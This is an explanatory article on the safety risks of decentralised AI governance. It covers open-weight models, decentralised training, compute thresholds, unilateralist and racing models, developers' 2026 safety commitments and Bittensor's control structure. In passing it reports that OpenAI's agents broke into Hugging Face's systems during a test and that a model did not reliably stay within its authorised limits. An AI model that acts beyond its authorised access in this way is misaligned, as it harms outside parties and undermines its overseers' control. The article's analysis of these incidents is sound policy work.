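# Safety Risks of Decentralised AI Governance: Control, Regulation and Funding

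## What does it mean to decentralise AI and its governance?

In decentralised AI governance, many parties share decisions about AI systems, and none can bind the others. These parties may be companies, volunteers, holders of a digital currency, national regulators or charitable foundations. Nobody designed the arrangement as a whole. Some developers publish their models for anyone to copy, some start-ups train models on borrowed computers in several countries, legislatures write different rules for the same product, and separate donors fund safety research.

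People disagree about whether decentralising AI makes it safer. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, argued that a few large companies would build AI around a narrow set of moral views and that wider participation would reduce the danger, though they also listed ways it could go wrong. (All three worked at Algovera, which uses blockchain technology to fund AI projects and supported the paper with a grant.) Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count the spread of power among the benefits of openly released models, but most of their framework deals with what a developer can no longer control after release.

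"Decentralised" is hard to define partly because it can refer to who trains and holds a model, who makes decisions about it, who regulates it, or who funds its safety work. A system is often centralised in one of these respects and decentralised in another.

### Who trains and holds a model

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how strongly each part of an input affects the output. Training sets these weights. In the main phase of training a language model, the software predicts the next fragment of an existing text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. It repeats this over billions or trillions of fragments. (Engineers call the fragments tokens, which are unrelated to the blockchain tokens described below.) After training, the computer can use the finished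 model to answer questions without changing the weights, which is called inference.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it. Many commercial developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send in questions, while others publish them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. An open-source model must also come with a licence to use, study, modify and share it, and on some views with its training data and code.

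Open-weight models are the clearest example of a mixed system. One company trains the model and chooses its data, safeguards and release date, but after release anyone can hold a copy. Tse and colleagues stress that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The company also cannot see who is running the model or why. If it finds a flaw, the fix reaches only users who choose to install it.

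Training can be spread out too, in two ways that policy discussions often confuse. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed separate names for them in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Distributed training takes place at several sites under one coordinating organisation. Decentralised training uses computers contributed by many parties and, in its full form, has no central coordinating entity. Both rely on the same recent methods, which let distant computers work for long stretches without exchanging data, but the motives differ. Large companies spread their training over several data centres because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. The biggest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, roughly the supply of 80,000 households. Decentralised projects want to pool the machines of people who could not afford a data centre, partly to counter the power of large companies.

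Kryś and colleagues arranged the possibilities in a grid, with one model as the example in each occupied box:

| | Computers in one location | Computers in many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: Grok 3, from xAI | Distributed: GPT-4.5, from OpenAI |
| Many parties | Hypothetical: several parties place their computers together | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1, from Prime Intellect |

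INTELLECT-1 does not fit neatly into its box in the grid. The start-up Prime Intellect trained this language model, which has 10 billion weights, over 42 days in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 contributors provided the computing power, some of them companies and some individuals known only by online handles. Up to 14 groups of processors ran at once, across five countries and three continents. Each group worked alone for about 38 minutes and then exchanged its changes to the model with the others around a ring, so no central server had to average the results. New participants copied the current state of the model from a machine already taking part.

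Decisions about the training run were centralised, even though all of that was dispersed. One team chose the mix of training text and changed it for roughly the last fifth of the run. A master register removed any machine that sent no signal for six seconds, and every machine was on one shared private network. When four of twelve groups dropped out together, the team decided to resume from a saved copy.

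Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways a training run can be centralised: all updates to the model pass through a single server, or an organisation assigns the tasks and monitors the machines. INTELLECT-1 had largely removed the central server, but an organisation still assigned tasks and monitored the machines. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralised by mid-2025, so the fourth box of their grid holds the nearest available case. The grid counts the parties that contribute computers, but far fewer may make the decisions.

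Inference can be dispersed independently of all this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might oversee inference, lists Petals and Bittensor among the networks that spread it over computers whose owners need not trust one another. Sometimes a single machine is enough, and Kryś and colleagues give the example of an Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that can run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Serving many users still takes specialised hardware, most of which is in data centres.

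### Who decides about it

In a company, the managers and the board decide what a model is for, which version is current and who may use it. Many decentralised projects use a blockchain for at least part of this. A blockchain is a shared record, kept by many computers, that grows in blocks, each cryptographically linked to the one before. The links make old entries hard to change. *A Security Perspective on the Web3 Paradigm* (Yaga and Mell, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a transaction ten blocks before the latest one, which participants can undo only by remaking all eleven blocks. There is no formal procedure for requesting this, and removal usually depends on long discussions among the organisations and users who maintain the chain.

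A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. It may carry votes, rewards or both. A token can represent ownership because its holder can transfer it but, unlike an ordinary digital file, cannot copy it. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs a procedure automatically and records the result there. For instance, it could release a payment once a vote has passed. A validator checks or scores the work of others, normally for a reward, and on some networks also produces the blocks. Many such networks are permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical rules can join without an operator's approval.

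With these parts people can build a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that takes decisions and holds funds through software on a blockchain, usually by votes weighted by tokens. Clifton and colleagues suggest that the members of a DAO could decide which AI projects receive money, who may use the results, and on what terms. They contrast this with Google in 2018, when about 4,000 employees petitioned against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare. Management gave up a military contract but remained free to change its mind, because the employees had no vote. A DAO's vote could be binding, but it is less clear whether it would represent anyone, because voting power depends on tokens. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could buy enough tokens to take over the organisation and its treasury, and that one person can operate many accounts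 and appear to be many people.

A multisig can also centralise control. It is an account that acts only when a set number of people approve with their keys, the secret codes that control it. Groups use multisigs so that a thief with one stolen key cannot empty the treasury. But if a DAO has ten thousand voters and a three-of-five multisig holds the power to change its software, any three of the five key holders can alter the system, whatever the voters prefer. Control over the code is then about as centralised as in a small firm, even though voting is dispersed.

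The same split also occurs in systems without a blockchain. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data, so hospitals, for example, do not have to hand over patient records. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues treat data, computation and coordination as separate things to decentralise. They criticise the usual form of federated learning because it disperses the data but leaves a central coordinator in control of access.

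### Who regulates it

Many authorities may still regulate a model that a single developer builds and runs on its own servers. Regulatory fragmentation means that the rules for the same AI system differ between countries, states or agencies, or are missing in some of them.

A compute threshold is an amount of computing used to train a model, above which legal duties apply to the model or its developer. The amount is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Legislators use computing as a rough proxy for what a model can do. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) lists four practical advantages of computing as a target for regulation: it is detectable, suppliers can withhold it, officials can count it, and few firms operate at the key points of its supply chain.

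The thresholds vary. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a US executive order that is no longer in force. While the order stood, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been above the European threshold and below the American one. INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion fragments of text, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per fragment). That is less than a hundredth of the European threshold. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

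### Who pays for the safety work

Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for ways to keep them under human control, and studying which rules might help. Developers pay for some of it, and governments and private foundations for more. Funding and technology need not be equally decentralised. The paper by Kryś and colleagues is a small example. It is about decentralised training, and its three authors list three institutions between them, but the lead author's financial support came from one large grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. Clifton and colleagues report that Algovera and SingularityNET instead decentralise funding, using blockchains to let a wider group choose which AI projects to fund.

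### What enforcing a safety norm requires

A norm might forbid anyone from running a certain model without the filter that blocks help with biological weapons. It could be a law, a licence term or a rule that a community has voted for. In each case, it has force only if someone can detect a breach, someone can be held accountable for it, and someone can stop or change the system.

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can fill all three roles. Its staff can find the misuse in their logs, a regulator or court knows whom to summon, and its engineers can close the account or change the model for every customer at once. The company may fail to do any of this, but others can then put pressure on it to act.

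Dispersal could weaken each role. Breaches may be harder to see, because a developer cannot watch people who run downloaded weights on their own machines, and training spread over many small sites is less conspicuous than training in a single large data centre. Responsibility may be harder to assign, because a harmful result can come from many small contributions. Singh and colleagues also warn that anonymity lets a malicious participant corrupt a shared system without being held accountable. The system may also be harder to stop, because peer-to-peer training gives a regulator no single point of control, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the "no off-switch problem".

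Decentralisation can also affect one of these roles without affecting the others. A public blockchain may let anyone see every vote but leave nobody able to reverse the outcome. Releasing a model's weights hides how people use it but lets outside researchers examine the model itself, which a closed developer can refuse to allow. Decentralised funding for safety research doesn't remove anyone's ability to shut a system down, though it may affect who has the skill and money to notice that something is wrong. A party that fills all three roles is not automatically a safeguard either. Jaghouar and colleagues defend decentralised training on the ground that concentration creates points of control that someone could capture or misuse.

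## Why might many independent decision-makers be less safe than one?

If several parties can each take a dangerous step without asking the others, the most willing of them decides whether it is taken. Researchers have modelled at least three ways this can go wrong: honest mistakes, uneven effort and competition. The conduct of the large AI developers in 2026 gives some evidence of how well these simple models describe real decisions.

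### One mistaken party is enough

Suppose ten laboratories can each build the same model, and publishing its weights would do more harm than good. Every laboratory means well, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single laboratory. In general, if n parties each err independently with probability p, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

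Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it to auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. In their model, each party estimates the value of an act with some random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one party acting alone goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate drifts further above the true value, and someone acts whenever the highest estimate is above zero.

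The risk depends largely on whether the parties make their mistakes independently. Laboratories that use the same tests and read the same research may well make the same mistakes. The table below gives the chance of a harmful release in the example if the ten laboratories never share a judgement, do so half the time, or always do.

| Who decides | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
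|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of ten | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| A majority of ten (at least six) | 0.0003% | 2.5% | 5% |

Separate decisions are less dangerous when laboratories share the same judgement, because ten laboratories that think alike are in effect one. Shared judgement also removes most of the benefit of voting. Voting helps because a majority of independent judges is almost never wrong, but if the same faulty test has misled all ten laboratories, they will all vote the wrong way.

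The comparison also assumes that the single decider is as careful and well-meaning as each of the ten. A single decider that erred more than 40% of the time would do worse than ten separate laboratories that each erred 5% of the time, and the model does not rule this out.

Another assumption is that the parties act on their own estimates without allowing for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the curse arises for naive agents, not for any group of agents as people wrongly assume. Bostrom and colleagues agree that a sufficiently rational party can correct for it. Such a party reasons that its choice only matters if everybody else has held back, and that their holding back is evidence against the act. It therefore acts only if its estimate of the act's value is well above zero. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve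 with a standard deviation of 1, as Bostrom and colleagues assume, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four.

To use that cut-off, a party has to know roughly how many others could act, which developers often don't know. A rival may also have held back because it lacked the skill to build the model, in which case its inaction is weak evidence of danger. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the full calculation in practice and suggest cruder rules. The parties could vote, or each could guess how a vote would go and abide by the guess. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias towards acting.

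They also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs. But if each AI laboratory obeys its own country's law and the laws differ, the curse applies to countries instead, because the country that views the act most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Voluntary restraint can sometimes make up for differing laws. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the suspension held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

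Many advances began with people whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own argument, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes it up. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better. They add that if earlier societies were far too deferential, the curse could have done good by offsetting that deference, but would still be a bias. That reasoning seems valid, but it leaves open whether AI developers today defer too much or too little. The objection also has less force where a mistake is permanent, as it can be with published model weights, which a developer can't recall. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia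 in 1859, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same arithmetic makes useful actions less likely when every party must agree. Suppose that ten parties can each veto a useful safety fix, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. At least one of them will then block the fix about 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a single decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A decentralised system can have both problems if anyone can release a model but changing a shared rule requires everyone's consent. Grant-makers who decide separately whether to fund a risky project also face the first problem.

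### Safety at the level of the least careful

If farmers on a low island each maintain the sea wall along their own land, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others have built. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link rule. Under this rule, the amount of a shared good equals the smallest amount that any one person provides, or X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer also described a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts.

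Under the weakest-link rule, farmers may settle on high or low walls, depending on what they expect of one another. Suppose each unit of wall costs a farmer 1 and each unit of the lowest height is worth 2 to every farmer. If all the farmers build to a height of 10, each gains 20, pays 10 and keeps 10. Nobody wants to build less, because that would also reduce the protection of their own land. But if the farmers expect one neighbour to stop at 4, anything they build above 4 is wasted, so they stop there too and each keeps only 4. This outcome is also stable, because no farmer can do better by changing height alone.

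The weakest-link rule does not always produce neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding, or leaving the cost to others, would be least common under this rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed this. The problem is harder when costs are hidden. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, analysed a version in which participants know only their own cost of contributing. Several stable outcomes remain possible even if the participants start out alike, and even the best of them is inefficient.

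The number of parties also matters. If each party's level of care were a random draw between 0 and 1, the least careful of n parties would have an expected level of 1/(n + 1). That is 0.5 with one party and about 0.09 with ten, even though the parties are no less careful on average.

Some parts of AI safety are like the sea wall, where the weakest section determines how well everyone is protected. If nine of ten equally capable models refuse to help with a biological weapon, a determined user will look for the tenth. Other parts are closer to the best-shot rule, where the best single effort determines the result for everyone. Once one laboratory has published a good method for detecting deception in a model, every laboratory can use it, so having many independent researchers may be an advantage. The sea wall comparison also applies only if the developers are about equally dangerous, since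 a careless developer with a weak model doesn't determine everyone's level of safety. Users must also be able to move freely to the least careful provider, which licensing or limits on computing power might prevent.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes rivalry, which the two models above leave out. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

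A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ determines how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If µ is high, a team gains little by dropping every precaution, compared with the spread in ability.

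Each team picks the level of precaution that is best for it, given what the others pick. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers s by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because an equally careful rival would succeed with probability s and the team would then lose e. The expected gain is εse/µ.
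- It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases that it would have won anyway. Those make up 1/n of the total, so the expected cost is ε/n.

These two incentives balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete precaution if that value exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team wins less often, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it, while the temptation to get ahead of the others stays the same.

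Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins but has to watch the runner-up. With a lead of Δ it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop precautions and overtake. The following risks of disaster come from putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas:

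| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

The zero in the first row follows from the rule that two ignorant teams take no risks when skill matters this much. Knowledge raises the risk because a weak team then knows it is weak, or a strong one knows a rival is close behind. Halving the enmity lowers the risk for five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%.

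Adding teams can sometimes make the race safer. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge is usually the more useful step.

These percentages show the direction of effects and are not forecasts. In the model, teams race for one prize, and once a team wins, the losers can do no harm. In practice, several companies sell comparable AI systems at once, and harm can occur without any company having won. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The model also leaves out regulators, customers who pay extra for a safe product, and any way for teams to make promises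 that others can check.

Many specialists nonetheless consider racing a serious risk. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists ranked "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe. On average, they put the chance of it causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6% if organisations carried on as before. Extreme centralisation of power was also in the top five. Assuming pragmatic countermeasures, their average estimate fell to 10% or below for competition but stayed above 10% for centralised power. These estimates are averaged opinions with no track record, but the panel evidently didn't think that giving one party all the control would solve the problem.

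### What the developers did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company expects of itself as its models improve. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model with full knowledge, in which the leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows.

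But later in the year developers did slow down on their own. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The race model can explain some of this. Its teams do take precautions when a disaster would harm them enough, and a company may learn from an incident that its models are riskier than it had believed. The model leaves out the possibility that caution is also profitable because an agent that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell.

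On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps that go beyond companies pausing separately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluator access, because it could not carry out the other two steps alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

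Altman's promise does not fit the race model well, since in that model rivals match each other's cuts. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the opposite effect, a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it because recruits, customers and journalists reward it. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take an interest in it. This evidence comes from an interested party, though the mechanism is plausible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that by competing at the frontier Anthropic also pushes others to build powerful AI sooner, and that this is a bad trade if the "top" is still not safe enough. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

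The companies' promises of access have since diverged. Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, on 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six people and cannot access user data, legal matters or the design of the models. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can request redactions only in categories defined beforehand.

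OpenAI followed on 16 November with a narrower arrangement for four organisations, including METR. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

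Outside evaluators could make the race safer if they let each company see that its rivals are keeping their promises. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the bad equilibrium, but the teams in their model cannot check whether others comply. A report on how well a rival's precautions work might therefore lower the risk, even though a report on how capable its models are could raise it. The number of evaluators also matters, because if most companies rely on METR, they will all miss the problems it misses. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each company to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. It also says that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings.

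Anthropic went further at the end of November, moving the start of training for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and the company transferred more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and promised to extend the delay if its safeguards were not good enough by January. Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so it was not leaving the market in the meantime.

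Anthropic's voluntary delay fits the race model fairly well if the company was ahead, because a leader in the model uses its lead to take precautions. Without a lead, the delay would be harder to reconcile with the model, because six weeks matters when rivals are close. Amodei himself said that the leading American companies are often a few months apart, and American and Chinese models six to twelve months apart. A better test would come if, in January, a rival was ahead and the safeguards were unfinished. Under the model, Anthropic would start training anyway, but Amodei has said that it would wait.

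Agreements between the companies have moved more slowly than these separate decisions, partly because competition law limits what rivals may agree. A pact to delay products can look like a cartel. Amodei suggested that governments might grant limited exemptions for safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. By early November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were offering laboratories legal advice on such pacts in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. The antitrust concern is reasonable. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety to justify rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

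The closest thing to a common agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Its corporate signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development and has no formal means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

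The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

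A public minimum standard for safeguards could help by giving each company grounds to expect that the others will at least meet it. It could also become the level at which they all stop. thezvi sees a hint of this in OpenAI's announcement of its evaluators, which cited the Accord but left out Altman's stronger promise. The Accord also binds only its signatories, so any other developer with comparable models and weaker safeguards can still set the level of protection for everyone.

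## Who controls an AI network that calls itself decentralised?

The White House Accord works through companies whose boards can order a change. Several AI networks claim to have no central body with that power. Anyone can join them and earn tokens for useful work, and supporters often say the networks belong to the community. Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded Bittensor, one of the best known, in 2019. Its supporters present it as an alternative to AI built by a handful of corporations, and it publishes enough about how it works for outsiders to check whether it is decentralised.

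### How Bittensor pays for work

Bittensor consists of many separate markets, called subnets. One subnet might pay for answers from a language model, another for data storage or predictions. According to Bittensor, each subnet has an owner who registered it and defines the task. Miners do the work, and validators score it. Validators need enough stake, meaning tokens that they or their supporters have committed to the network.

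The network's main token is TAO, and its supply is capped at 21 million. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the current rate as 0.5 new TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day. Each subnet also has its own token, called alpha, which people trade against TAO. The higher the average recent price of a subnet's alpha, the more of the new TAO goes to its trading pool, so traders largely decide which subnets grow.

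A formula introduced in July 2026 reduces weak subnets' share of TAO. A subnet with share s keeps a fraction 1/(1 + (θ/s)³) of that share, where θ is a midpoint set by default to the share of the subnet ranked 32nd. The network then rescales all the shares to add up to one. Before rescaling, a subnet at the midpoint keeps half its share, one with twice the midpoint share keeps 89%, and one with half the midpoint share keeps 11%.

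Within a subnet, the usual split of new alpha is 18% to the owner, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the validators and the people who staked with them. Validators' scores determine how much each miner gets. To stop one validator from favouring a friend, the network finds the highest score for each miner that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. Bittensor's documentation gives this example with three validators:

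| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator 2 | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator 3 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest score allowed | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 26% | 41% | 33% |

Validator 1 would give miner 1 most of the money, but validators with only 40% of the stake support a score above 0.20, so the formula cuts the score to 0.20. Without the cut, miner 1 would have received 33.5% of the pay. The protection fails if validators with more than half the stake work together. The formula also rewards whatever the validators measure. A subnet owner could include safety in the scoring, but the formula does not require it.

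### Who can change the rules

None of these participants controls the software that sets the rules. Upgrades and other privileged operations go through an account called sudo, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. A three-member group called the Triumvirate holds this account as a multisig, and its three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation. There is no on-chain voting, and the developers have removed the code for an earlier voting system.

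Blockworks' *Token Transparency Bittensor*, a disclosure form about the project, states that only the Triumvirate can pause or upgrade the chain, and that two of its three keys are enough to do so. Its members are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names. People who stake TAO can steer new tokens towards a subnet but cannot vote on the rules.

Block production is also closed, because under the present system, proof of authority, only approved validators (not the ones who score miners) can produce or finalise blocks. A block becomes final when more than two-thirds of their voting weight supports it. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* states that neither running a node nor holding TAO makes someone one of these validators. Blockworks reports that a second organisation, the Rao Foundation, operates the approved nodes. An organisation in that position could presumably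 leave out transactions it disliked, though outsiders can check every block it produces.

| Role | What the holder decides | How someone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | How to do a subnet's task | Registers on the subnet |
| Scoring validator | How much each miner earns | Attracts enough stake |
| Subnet owner | What the task is and how validators score it | Registers a subnet or takes one over |
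| TAO staker | Which subnets and validators to back | Buys and stakes tokens |
| Block producer | Which transactions enter the chain | Receives approval through the privileged account |
| Triumvirate member | Whether the chain's software changes or pauses | Receives an appointment from the Opentensor Foundation |

Most Bittensor participants have one of the roles in the first four rows, which are open to newcomers. Whoever holds the last two roles can change the terms for everyone else. The two foundations also have close links. Steeves was chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation until February 2026 and is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation.

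Outsiders can see upgrades before they are installed but have no formal way to block them. The Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* describes an upgrade that needed two approvals. An automated build system gave one, and the Triumvirate had to give the other. Anyone could build the software from the published code and compare the result with what the Triumvirate was about to install, which helps people detect a bad change.

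Some of the upgrades affect who earns money and who keeps a business. Bittensor's *Releases* lists at least a dozen upgrades between July and October 2026. One introduced the formula that takes TAO from weak subnets, and another, in August, changed how hard it is to take a subnet away from its owner. Two signatures were enough for each of these changes.

Stakers used to have more say. According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), a proposal once needed both approval from a majority of the Senate and a final step by a Triumvirate member. The Senate had up to twelve seats, for the validators with the most stake behind them. An attacker would have had to control one Triumvirate member and most of the Senate, whereas two stolen keys might be enough now that the Senate is gone.

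A small group has advantages while software is young and changes quickly. In an account of its plans, Bittensor calls the Triumvirate a "centralized model" and argues that it was useful in getting the network started. The best evidence for this is the response to the theft of July 2024. A corrupted version of Bittensor's software package had let attackers steal users' keys, and on 2 July they began to empty wallets, taking about $8 million in TAO. The Opentensor Foundation ordered a halt. By its own account the next day, it put the approved block producers behind a firewall and switched the chain to a safe mode about 35 minutes after the thefts began.

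The halt probably saved some users a lot of money. It also showed that one organisation could stop everyone's transactions without asking them. An organisation that can stop a theft this quickly could also use that power for a bad reason, or refuse to use it when it should.

### The planned voting system

Bittensor's developers have designed a replacement for the sudo account. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out the procedure:

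1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. Two votes in favour send the change on to review. Two votes against, or no decision in time, end it.
3. A review group of at most 32 accounts can vote during a delay. The delay starts at 24 hours and stretches to as much as 48 hours as votes against accumulate.
4. If at least 75% vote in favour, the change takes effect at the next block. If at least 51% vote against, it is cancelled.
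5. If neither happens, the change takes effect automatically when the delay ends.

The review group has two sets of 16 seats. The owners of the highest-priced subnets get one set, and the validators with the most stake get the other. Both sets change every 60 days. Someone who qualifies for both with the same account has only one vote.

The number of votes needed to block a change depends on whether the 51% refers to all eligible voters or only to those who vote. If it referred only to votes cast, a single vote against could cancel a change when no one else voted. The developer l0r1s (2025) explains in *Governance* that the system fixes the list of eligible voters when review opens, so that later changes in membership cannot alter the "threshold denominator". The percentages therefore appear to be shares of everyone on the list, including people who never vote.

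| Accounts in the review group | Votes against needed to cancel | Votes in favour needed to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (nobody qualifies twice) | 17 | 24 |
| 24 (eight qualify twice) | 13 | 18 |
| 16 (all qualify twice) | 9 | 12 |

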